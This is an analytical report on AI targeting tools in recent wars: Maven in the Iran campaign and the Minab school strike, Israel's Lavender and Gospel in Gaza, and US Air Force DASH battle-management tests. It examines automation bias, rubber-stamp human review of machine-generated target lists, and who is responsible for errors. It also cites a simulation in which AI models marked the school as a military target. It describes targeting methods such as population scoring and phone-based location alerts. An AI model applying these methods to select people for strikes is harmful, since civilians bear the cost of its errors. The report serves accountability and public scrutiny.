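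The best-known measure of the labour Maven saves comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice and refined the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The Iraq cell, reputedly the most efficient in American military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

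The figures are authentic, but the comparison is imprecise. Probasco was studying how the Army developed the software, and she relied on unattributed interviews and a development exercise in June 2023. She does not define performance where she makes the comparison, so the 20 may have matched the 2,000 in targets per hour, in time from sighting to shot, or in accuracy.

The staff in Iraq also worked under harder conditions, fighting a war against people who hid and shot back. In Scarlet Dragon, units work up from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers are close by, so soldiers who noticed that an algorithm did worse in changing weather could ask them to improve it. No families live next to the targets on a range, so the exercise could hardly test for the most serious mistakes, those that harm civilians.

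The headcounts may not cover the same kinds of people either. "Benefitted from" suggests that the larger number includes supporting staff outside the cell, whereas the 20 all worked in it. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and none of their engineers are counted in the total. Satellites and networks also improved a great deal in the twenty years between the two cells, regardless of AI.

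Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such technology his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures allow a rough check of the drop from 2,000 people to 20. If the same split applied to the 2,000 and software removed all the collecting, the remaining analysis would occupy 60 people. Reaching 20 would require faster analysis, less analysis, or a narrower definition of who is counted. Cukor was speaking loosely and has a stake in the project, but his figures make it believable that staff could be greatly reduced without any loss of judgment, because most of the work removed would have been fetching and copying.

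The two cells belonged to different organisations two decades apart, so the difference in their size does not show that the Army abolished 1,980 posts. There is no sign of a matching cut in targeting staff. The Army wanted each person to handle more targets. Its leaders hoped that firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike a target. If a cell of 20 made that many, with each person deciding alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

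Such a cell also could not do its job without its software, because 20 people cannot do by hand the work that 2,000 did. The Department had a similar problem when it wanted to stop using Claude after its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Department had depended on one AI vendor in its classified systems and could not easily switch to another model.

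### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The government's most precise figure for AI's part in the campaign comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI in Mississippi under the Clean Air Act over the power supply for its AI. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened computing that supports military operations.

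Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer, supported xAI in a pollution lawsuit with a sworn declaration. He said that the military uses a version of xAI's Grok model within Maven and that it had enabled American forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", as Common Dreams reported. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reported that the declaration is authentic. Stanley aimed to show the court what the military would lose if xAI could not keep improving Grok, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). He therefore had a reason to make Grok's contribution sound large, and nobody in the case had much reason to ask him how people reviewed the targets.

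It is unclear how much Grok did. *The Pentagon Used xAI's Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026), from the newsletter Control Plane, interprets the declaration as crediting the whole system, of which Grok was a part. Claude is the only language model that CSIS names in Maven. Both models may have been running, but the computer vision and the pairing algorithm do not need either one.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours comes to one every 2.9 minutes. A single reviewer working without a break would have had that long for each target. Twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each checking different targets, would have had about 58 minutes per target.

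Several people might have had to share the 58 minutes, because a target traditionally passes through an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander. If the 20 reviewers were spread evenly over those five jobs, each would have had between 11 and 12 minutes. That is enough time to look at a recent photograph and read a short file, but not to do much research.

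These figures assume that officers reviewed all the targets during the 96 hours. They surely reviewed many of them earlier, because planners chose targets for the opening day before the war began. If officers had approved 1,500 of the 2,000 in advance, the other 500 would have come up once every 11.5 minutes, and each of 20 reviewers would have had nearly four hours per target. The lower figures apply if officers had approved few in advance.

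The slower pace over a longer period is consistent with an opening burst of prepared strikes. More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is one every 86 seconds or less. Klare reported that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or one about every 4.2 minutes. The 38-day average is about a third of the first day's pace.

The Department has not published the number of reviewers, the share of targets it planned beforehand or the number of targets that reviewers rejected. The speed of the campaign alone therefore cannot show whether people judged each target or approved the list without scrutiny. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this only by describing an interface that lets analysts validate labels quickly. Records of the analysts' decisions would be needed to establish whether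 they validated the labels well.

### Supporting the kill chain or controlling it

Commanders have said publicly throughout that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In May, *Army Leaders Say AI Empowers Commanders* (Lacdan, 2026) quoted Neil Thurgood, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Army's office for critical technologies, as saying that AI "is not designed to replace the commander".

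Several retired officers defended the use of AI in targeting to Task & Purpose. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff often left information unused because there were too few analysts to process it. This is a serious argument for the system, since nobody can notice a missile launcher or a playground in unwatched video. David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, drew the line between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". His test, like the directive's, is appropriate human judgment.

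Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of Army Futures Command, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran do aim to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who had pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria, pointed out that the land mine is an old autonomous weapon that cannot tell friend from foe, and used the example to argue for good data, thorough validation and human oversight.

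Deptula's distinction is useful for weapons that choose their own targets but harder to apply to Maven, because software can heavily influence a decision without making it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), by two researchers at the National Defense University, describes how this happens. The software ranks and filters the options before an officer sees them, and the pace leaves her little time to look for others. She keeps the authority but becomes more of a supervisor. As the system proves fast and consistent, she questions it less. She may then judge the result of a strike from the same data that led to it, so an error in the data can also hide the mistake.

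Annett and Giordano argue this but report no experiment of their own. Some serving officers share the concern. Major General Denise McPhail, who commands the organisation that runs the Army's networks, said in May that AI empowers commanders but that critical thinking belongs to humans, "so we can't be over-reliant on it". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worried that automation bias could turn the approval of targets into a formality.

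### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts put the death toll above 170. It was the deadliest American targeting error of this century by number of children killed.

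Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, officials later said. In the first week of March, two officials told Stewart and Ali that military investigators thought the United States was likely responsible (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The Pentagon has not published the findings. Most public information about them comes from unnamed officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg, in an account the Los Angeles Times published in September.

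By that account, the school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main military intelligence database still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. In February 2026, staff fed the old entry into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

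People had misclassified the school in the database and left the error there for years. There is no evidence that a model mistook the school for a barracks. In that sense, the officials who told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology seem to have been right. In November the testing firm Vals reported that, in a simulation, current AI models often marked the school as a military target in satellite images. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* noted that the simulation did not establish that any of these models contributed to the strike.

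The better-supported link to AI concerns what staff expected of Maven. Officials involved in the investigation said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven.

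If both accounts are accurate, nobody was checking that the building was still what the database listed it as. The staff had left that task to the software, which was not doing it, and apparently assumed that it had been done. This differs slightly from automation bias, since nobody choosing the targets seems to have had better evidence to set aside. An organisation chart would still have shown a human at every stage, and Deptula could fairly classify the AI as supporting the kill chain.

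Speed probably made the mistake more likely. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was also a way to protect American troops. The officials said that this left less time to finalise targets. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and explain how each one served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. Planners who could prepare only a tenth as many targets might not have reached this one on the first day, and would have had fewer others competing for their attention, though they might still have used the same faulty entry.

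Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work near a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review was optional but had become routine, yet none of them reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. A review might not have caught the error, but one person could hardly have done that work for more than 1,000 targets. No software took over these posts. The Department cut them while it was buying the ability to strike faster, which increased the need for the specialists' work.

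United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. The Department declined to comment on their report.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers may have missed. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Central Command's staff apparently thought they already had a similar check in February. A function that compares each entry with recent images could well prevent a repeat of the Minab strike, provided that someone at Central Command knows what it checks and remains responsible for what it doesn't.

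All the findings about over-reliance on AI still depend on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, also a Bloomberg story, repeated them in October without adding an independent source. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN story that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. Officials said in the autumn that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Department said it was still under way. The House committee's version of the defence bill would give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. The Department appears not to have released the report by early December.

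## Lavender and the approval of targets in Gaza

The Israeli military's counterpart to "empower, not replace" is a heading on its website, "Supporting Analysts, Not Replacing Them". The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published the page in June 2024 (last updated October 2026) to answer press reports about two systems that its intelligence staff used in Gaza. The systems are Lavender, which deals with people, and Habsora, called the Gospel in English-language reports, which deals with buildings and other structures.

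One Israeli officer told journalists that he approved people Lavender had marked as targets after checking each one for about 20 seconds. The IDF says that analysts investigate every target and commanders decide on every strike. The software does not launch attacks by itself in either account, so the dispute is about how much people did to check each target before approving it.

### How the two systems differ

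Israel set up a targeting directorate before the war to avoid running short of targets. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts built a bank of militant targets from drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. The Gospel speeds up that work by suggesting which structures an analyst should research. Drawing on media reports, Human Rights Watch (2024) says the system proposes military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military reportedly hits to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

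Lavender scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to a militant group, or how close they are to one. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, describe the method in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Developers start with data on a fairly small group of known militants. The algorithm finds patterns in that data, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the group. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it can become a target.

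This technique, positive-unlabelled learning, doesn't need a set of known civilians, so the algorithm can learn what militants have in common more easily than what separates them from their neighbours. The examples may also have been too broad, since Fortune (2024) mentioned civil defence workers among the training data.

Much of what outsiders know about Lavender's design comes from two officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. One described a tool "for finding new terrorists" in a presentation in February 2023. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The other, the unit's commander Yossi Sariel, wrote a book in 2021 about a similar "target machine". He said in it that sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, could make a person more suspicious. Many civilians change phones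 and addresses when war drives them from their homes, so these changes would be a weaker sign of militancy just when the army most needed reliable signs.

A person's military status is also harder to check than a building's. An analyst can compare a supposed barracks with a recent photograph, which apparently nobody did for the school in Minab, but no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed wing. People also move, so another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works.

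### The 20-second check

Demand for targets was intense from the start. In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Sariel had foreseen the problem in his book, calling people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

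Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the main account of how the army sped up the approval of targets. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that in the first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

According to these sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. The officers did not have to thoroughly examine why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

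The remaining check was whether the person was male. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake, and an officer could often check by listening to the person's voice. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes him as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

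The figures differ in how well they are supported. The 37,000 figure comes from the investigation's sources, and no public document confirms it. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long he spent on each target. The error rate comes from an internal check that the army has not published.

Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 insiders for their documentary *NAZA*, which opened in Venice in September 2026. One insider gave higher figures than those reported earlier, putting Lavender's margin of error at 15 percent and saying that it had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objected that the film does not verify such claims independently, seldom identifies a speaker's role, and gave the IDF no chance to respond before its release. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered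 that its reporting drew on more than 100 sources and leaked classified documents, according to Arab News' *'NAZA' team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*. Both sets of figures may be right, since one person can have several phones and an error rate changes with the threshold.

### The Israeli military's account

According to the IDF, an analyst examines the intelligence and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing sources, not a list of confirmed operatives, and says a person's presence in it cannot be the only ground for treating him as a target.

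IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported that in April 2024 the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. This part of the denial is hard to accept, because fourteen months earlier an IDF officer had described a machine-learning tool for that purpose. The statement could be true if the IDF counts only identification by a human, but then it doesn't contradict the claim that software produced the names.

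The rest of the reply is mostly about rules, while Abraham's sources described what people did during particular weeks. An army that is short of targets can suspend a strict procedure or tolerate its neglect. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts partly compatible and identified the open question as whether analysts vetted Lavender's results before passing them on for a strike. The IDF says its rules require this vetting, but it has not published how long analysts took or how many names they rejected.

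A serious objection to the sources' account is that intelligence officers don't order strikes. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* accuses the filmmakers of treating early assessments as final decisions. If a commander or lawyer later rechecked who the man was, the 20-second approval would matter much less.

However, the later stages of approval mostly don't check whether the target was identified correctly. A proportionality assessment weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target, and it takes that value from the intelligence file. If the file wrongly identifies a civilian as a militant, even a careful assessment will count his death as a military gain. The sources also told Abraham that the army had set allowances for civilian deaths in advance for certain categories of target. The IDF says that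 it assesses each strike separately and that its procedures forbid strikes by category.

The IDF has some independent support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states in a footnote that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. It cites a December 2024 Washington Post report, also carried by NZ Herald, in which an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. According to The Jerusalem Post, the same report described a debate among senior officers about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. An officer could still give a compulsory sign-off quickly, so the evidence neither confirms nor rules out the alleged 20-second approvals.

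### What the check could catch

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10 percent of them were marked wrongly, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. For a sample of 300 names, chance alone would leave a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The rate also applies only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like the known militants, and a larger share of them will be mistakes. These figures count errors on the list, not people killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on it.

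At 20 seconds a name, one officer would need about 206 hours to go through the whole list, and twenty officers could finish it in little more than ten hours each. The officer who spoke of dozens a day was handling far fewer names than that pace allowed. Fifty names would have taken him about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. If he had done nothing else in an eight-hour shift, he could have spent more than nine minutes on each one.

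Analysts could also have spent longer checking every name on the list. At 20 minutes a name, the work would have taken about 12,300 hours, or 15 or 16 working days for 100 analysts, and the targeting directorate had hundreds of staff. They had other work to do and commanders wanted targets at once, but the size of the list did not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

Checking a target's sex catches an error only when the person wrongly listed is a woman. Lavender selected people who resembled militants, nearly all of whom were men, so the people it listed by mistake were probably mostly men too. The check would therefore have caught fewer errors than if the mistakes had been random, when about half would have been women. If one in ten of 3,700 wrong entries was a woman, the officers would have removed 370 names and approved the other 3,330, and the error rate would have fallen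 from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

The errors that matter most occur when Lavender marks a man as a militant because his data looks the same as a militant's. He might be a relative who calls a militant every day, a policeman in the militant's chat group or someone who now has the militant's old phone. To tell such men from militants, the officers would need the content of a conversation or a second source, and they reportedly did not have to check either.

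Checking only that a target was male also produced little evidence for improving the software, because developers could not tell from such an approval which of the men were civilians. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while the military was using it.

Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented another kind of harm. Abraham's sources said that the army systematically attacked marked men at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore kill his wife and children too, or kill them while he was elsewhere. In *NAZA*, one interviewee describes a night of strikes that killed the families of several Hamas commanders while the commanders were out fighting. The Times of Israel notes that the film gives no date or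 further detail. The newspaper also reports that senior IDF officials estimate two to three civilian deaths for every militant killed in the war, and most of those deaths may have involved no mistake by Lavender.

### Who answers for a wrong name

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers can't foresee everything a learning machine will do, and they may have warned that it would sometimes err. The commander sends it into battle, but does not control which targets it attacks if it really chooses them itself. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

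Lavender does not fit this argument well, because it is not a weapon and people approved each target before it was bombed. They could not foresee which names were wrong, but according to the sources they knew roughly how many were. An artillery officer who shells a street does not know whom he will hit either, and few people would say that this leaves a gap in responsibility.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had nearly the opposite worry, that people will blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator closest to an automated system's accident absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The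 pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, were left with a confusing situation and later received much of the blame.

The officer with 20 seconds is in a similar position. He approves the target, and the IDF's published rules require a thorough and independent examination. An investigator who compared his 20-second check with those rules would conclude that he broke them. If his superiors had told him that he need not look any further, he would be taking the blame for following their instructions. He would still bear some of the blame, since he knew about the errors and could have asked for more information, but he did not design the procedure.

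The best answer to Sparrow is to point to the people who designed it. They accepted 90 percent as good enough, set the threshold, and decided that junior militants were worth bombing in their homes. They had the figures and could have chosen differently. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that over-reliance on decision-support software is usually the operator's error, unless the procedure tells operators to follow the software's recommendations without thinking. *NAZA*'s makers likewise said their subject was orders and accepted practices, not rogue soldiers, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026).

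Holding commanders answerable closes the gap in principle, but it requires evidence of who set each threshold, when they set it, and what error rate they had seen. The IDF has published no such record. Investigators may also focus on individual attacks and miss the decision to trust the list. Ben Daniel points out that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, whereas that decision covered thousands of people at once. Each file could look defensible by itself, with a male suspect, a high score and an officer's approval, even though the commander who authorised the procedure had accepted some 3,700 wrong names in advance.

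*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, because the second kind lets people delegate the choice of who might die. As the IDF describes it, Lavender belongs to the first group. An analyst who uses it to find leads, investigates them and can reject them still makes the decision, and has better information for it. This is what the Pentagon meant by empowering servicemembers in 2018.

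In Abraham's account, the officer kept his post, but Lavender replaced him in judging whether each target was a militant. He checked only that the target's voice was a man's, which the army could have automated with simple software. Lavender applied a threshold that the officer's superiors had chosen. If the account is accurate, the system empowered those superiors, who could now put thousands of people on a target list with one decision.

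## Human and machine in United States Air Force tests

People outside the forces that struck Iran and Gaza cannot compare the targets those forces' staffs approved with the targets the staffs would have approved without software. The United States Air Force tried to make that kind of comparison in experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 and 2026, when it gave crews similar problems with and without AI tools and published some of the scores. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have also tested software that flies fighter aircraft, first against a pilot in a simulator and later against one in the air.

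### The DASH experiments

The Las Vegas experiments concern battle management. An air battle manager works in a radar aircraft or a ground control centre, follows the fighting and directs other crews. If an enemy launcher appears, she has to find a suitably armed aircraft within reach. She often also needs a second weapon on another aircraft, a reconnaissance aircraft and a data link between them. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part in 2025, called assembling these "a very slow process".

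The Air Force named the series DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each event lasts two weeks. Programmers write tools, and battle managers try them in simulated fights and tell the programmers what is wrong. The scenarios are unclassified so that companies can take part quickly, and the Air Force keeps the companies anonymous. Each event in 2025 tested one piece of the Transformational Model, a method that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

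In the first event, in April 2025, a staff of Americans and Canadians worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with the tools they decided seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. That is about one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the project, claimed in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that machine support could improve the quality of decisions as well as their speed. He reported only one thing about errors, which was that the machines' were "on par with human error".

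This design comes close to what a test of the "empower, not replace" principle needs, because the same people did the work with and without AI. Its weakness is that they used AI in the second run, after they had already practised. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. Having half the crews use AI first would have helped separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

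The second event, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers watched crews work unaided, then built their tools. Crews with AI competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three.

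By those figures the machine was 120 times as fast and gave a little over three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast and gave 30 times as many options. The two officers were presumably describing different tools or measurements, but too little has been published to reconcile their figures. The machines were clearly faster and gave more options, but none of these multiples is reliable.

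Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew can read 300 plans, so the tools ranked them by how well they fit the commander's intent and the situation. A battle manager who looks only at the top five has in effect let the software discard the other 295. The quality of the ranking then matters more than the number of options, and the Air Force has published nothing about how often the best plan was near the top.

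The Department of War said the software was as accurate as the humans. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. General Claude was more guarded, saying that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, where the sensor would not work well. He blamed the problem partly on the short preparation time and expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

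A battle manager who knows the weapon and the weather will notice that mistake quickly. But the tools also proposed using Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which Air Force crews seldom direct. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, though a satellite might do it without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He was therefore least equipped to check the suggestions that helped him most, which were the ones he would not have thought of himself. To judge such plans rather than merely accept them, crews need more training than they would without the tools.

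### How good were the machine's plans?

The best-known result comes from the third event, in September 2025, when American, Canadian and British crews and seven software teams produced full courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

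Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the Air Force judged the plans itself. The Air Force appears not to have published who the judges were, how many plans they graded, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. It published a score only for the best of the seven tools. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best human crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew.

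Ohlund supplied most of the other caveats. His team had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and under stress the humans forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best software did not. But people at the company with the 97 percent score had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its algorithm, and the machine's time of under a minute does not include that work.

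The September test only partly included weather, which had led the software to make mistakes in July. The simulation could not handle weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now keep infrared weapons away from clouds. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

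The result is still relevant even though the humans were tired and working beyond their abilities, because crews in a large war would be too. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund explains his concern that better networks bring operators more data than they can absorb. An experiment that overloads operators tests the situation in which he expects them to need help.

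### The missing score

The September figures compare machine plans with human plans but include no score for a crew using the machine, even though the Air Force intends to fight that way. Readers cannot infer that score from the other two, because making a plan and checking one are different skills.

Suppose a crew reviews 100 plans from a tool whose plans are viable 97 percent of the time. The crew rejects two thirds of the unviable plans and a tenth of the viable ones. If it replaces each rejected plan with one of its own, and 48 percent of those are viable, it ends up with about 93 viable plans, fewer than the 97 it would have had by approving everything. If it asks the tool for each replacement instead, it ends up with about 99.

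If the same crew used a tool that is right 70 percent of the time, like the one from July, and replaced rejected plans with its own, it would finish with about 76 good plans out of 100, six more than the tool alone. The crew's review and planning skills are the same in both cases, but its involvement improves the weaker tool's results and worsens the stronger one's. The error rates for the review are invented, but the example shows why the Air Force needs to measure how crews and tools perform together, and to know what crews do after rejecting a plan.

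The tools save enough time for crews to review plans. A crew that gets a plan in one minute and spends nine minutes examining it still finishes in about half the 19 minutes it needed before. Crews could instead use the saved time to work on more problems. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools from the first three events in a larger experiment, described in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six tasks in an hour, up from one, according to 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports. If that is right, each task still took 10 to 12 minutes, so the crew was probably doing more than pressing a button. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

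Participants' descriptions also suggest that they still had real work to do. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some of the outputs in September were "about 80% solutions" and that the AI gave her crew a starting point without replacing them. Finishing an incomplete plan takes tactical judgment, but as the tools improve there will be less to finish, and her job will move towards choosing among complete plans. The defence writer Tuva Siegel reported that Ohlund wants computers to work through the options and give commanders a menu of decisions. A good menu can help a commander decide faster and perhaps better, but she also needs a way to notice options it leaves out.

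The Air Force has begun to measure operators' workload as well as the quality of plans. Researchers collected workload data at another DASH event, which ended in September 2026 and had a member of the Space Force leading the crew. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Operators need that spare capacity to exercise judgment, though a low workload could also mean that they have stopped checking the machine's output.

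### Which work to hand over

In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a brief for Georgetown's CSET, Sweeney (2025) proposes that the Air Force give machines the tasks that are simple but mentally tiring and keep people on the complex ones. In his example, four fighters are defending a valuable aircraft, and at least two must always stay with it, when the air refuelling tanker moves to an unplanned place.

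An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the tanker is 20 minutes away and refuelling a pair takes ten minutes, so the first pair is gone for 50 minutes. The second pair then needs 20 minutes to reach the tanker, so it must start with 70 minutes of fuel plus a reserve. If the tanker moves ten minutes farther away, the first pair is gone for 70 minutes and the second needs 30 to reach the tanker, which raises the fuel it needs by 30 minutes, to 100 plus the reserve. The sum is easy at a desk, but a pilot watching for missiles may well get it wrong. A computer can do it for her without taking over anything she would call judgment.

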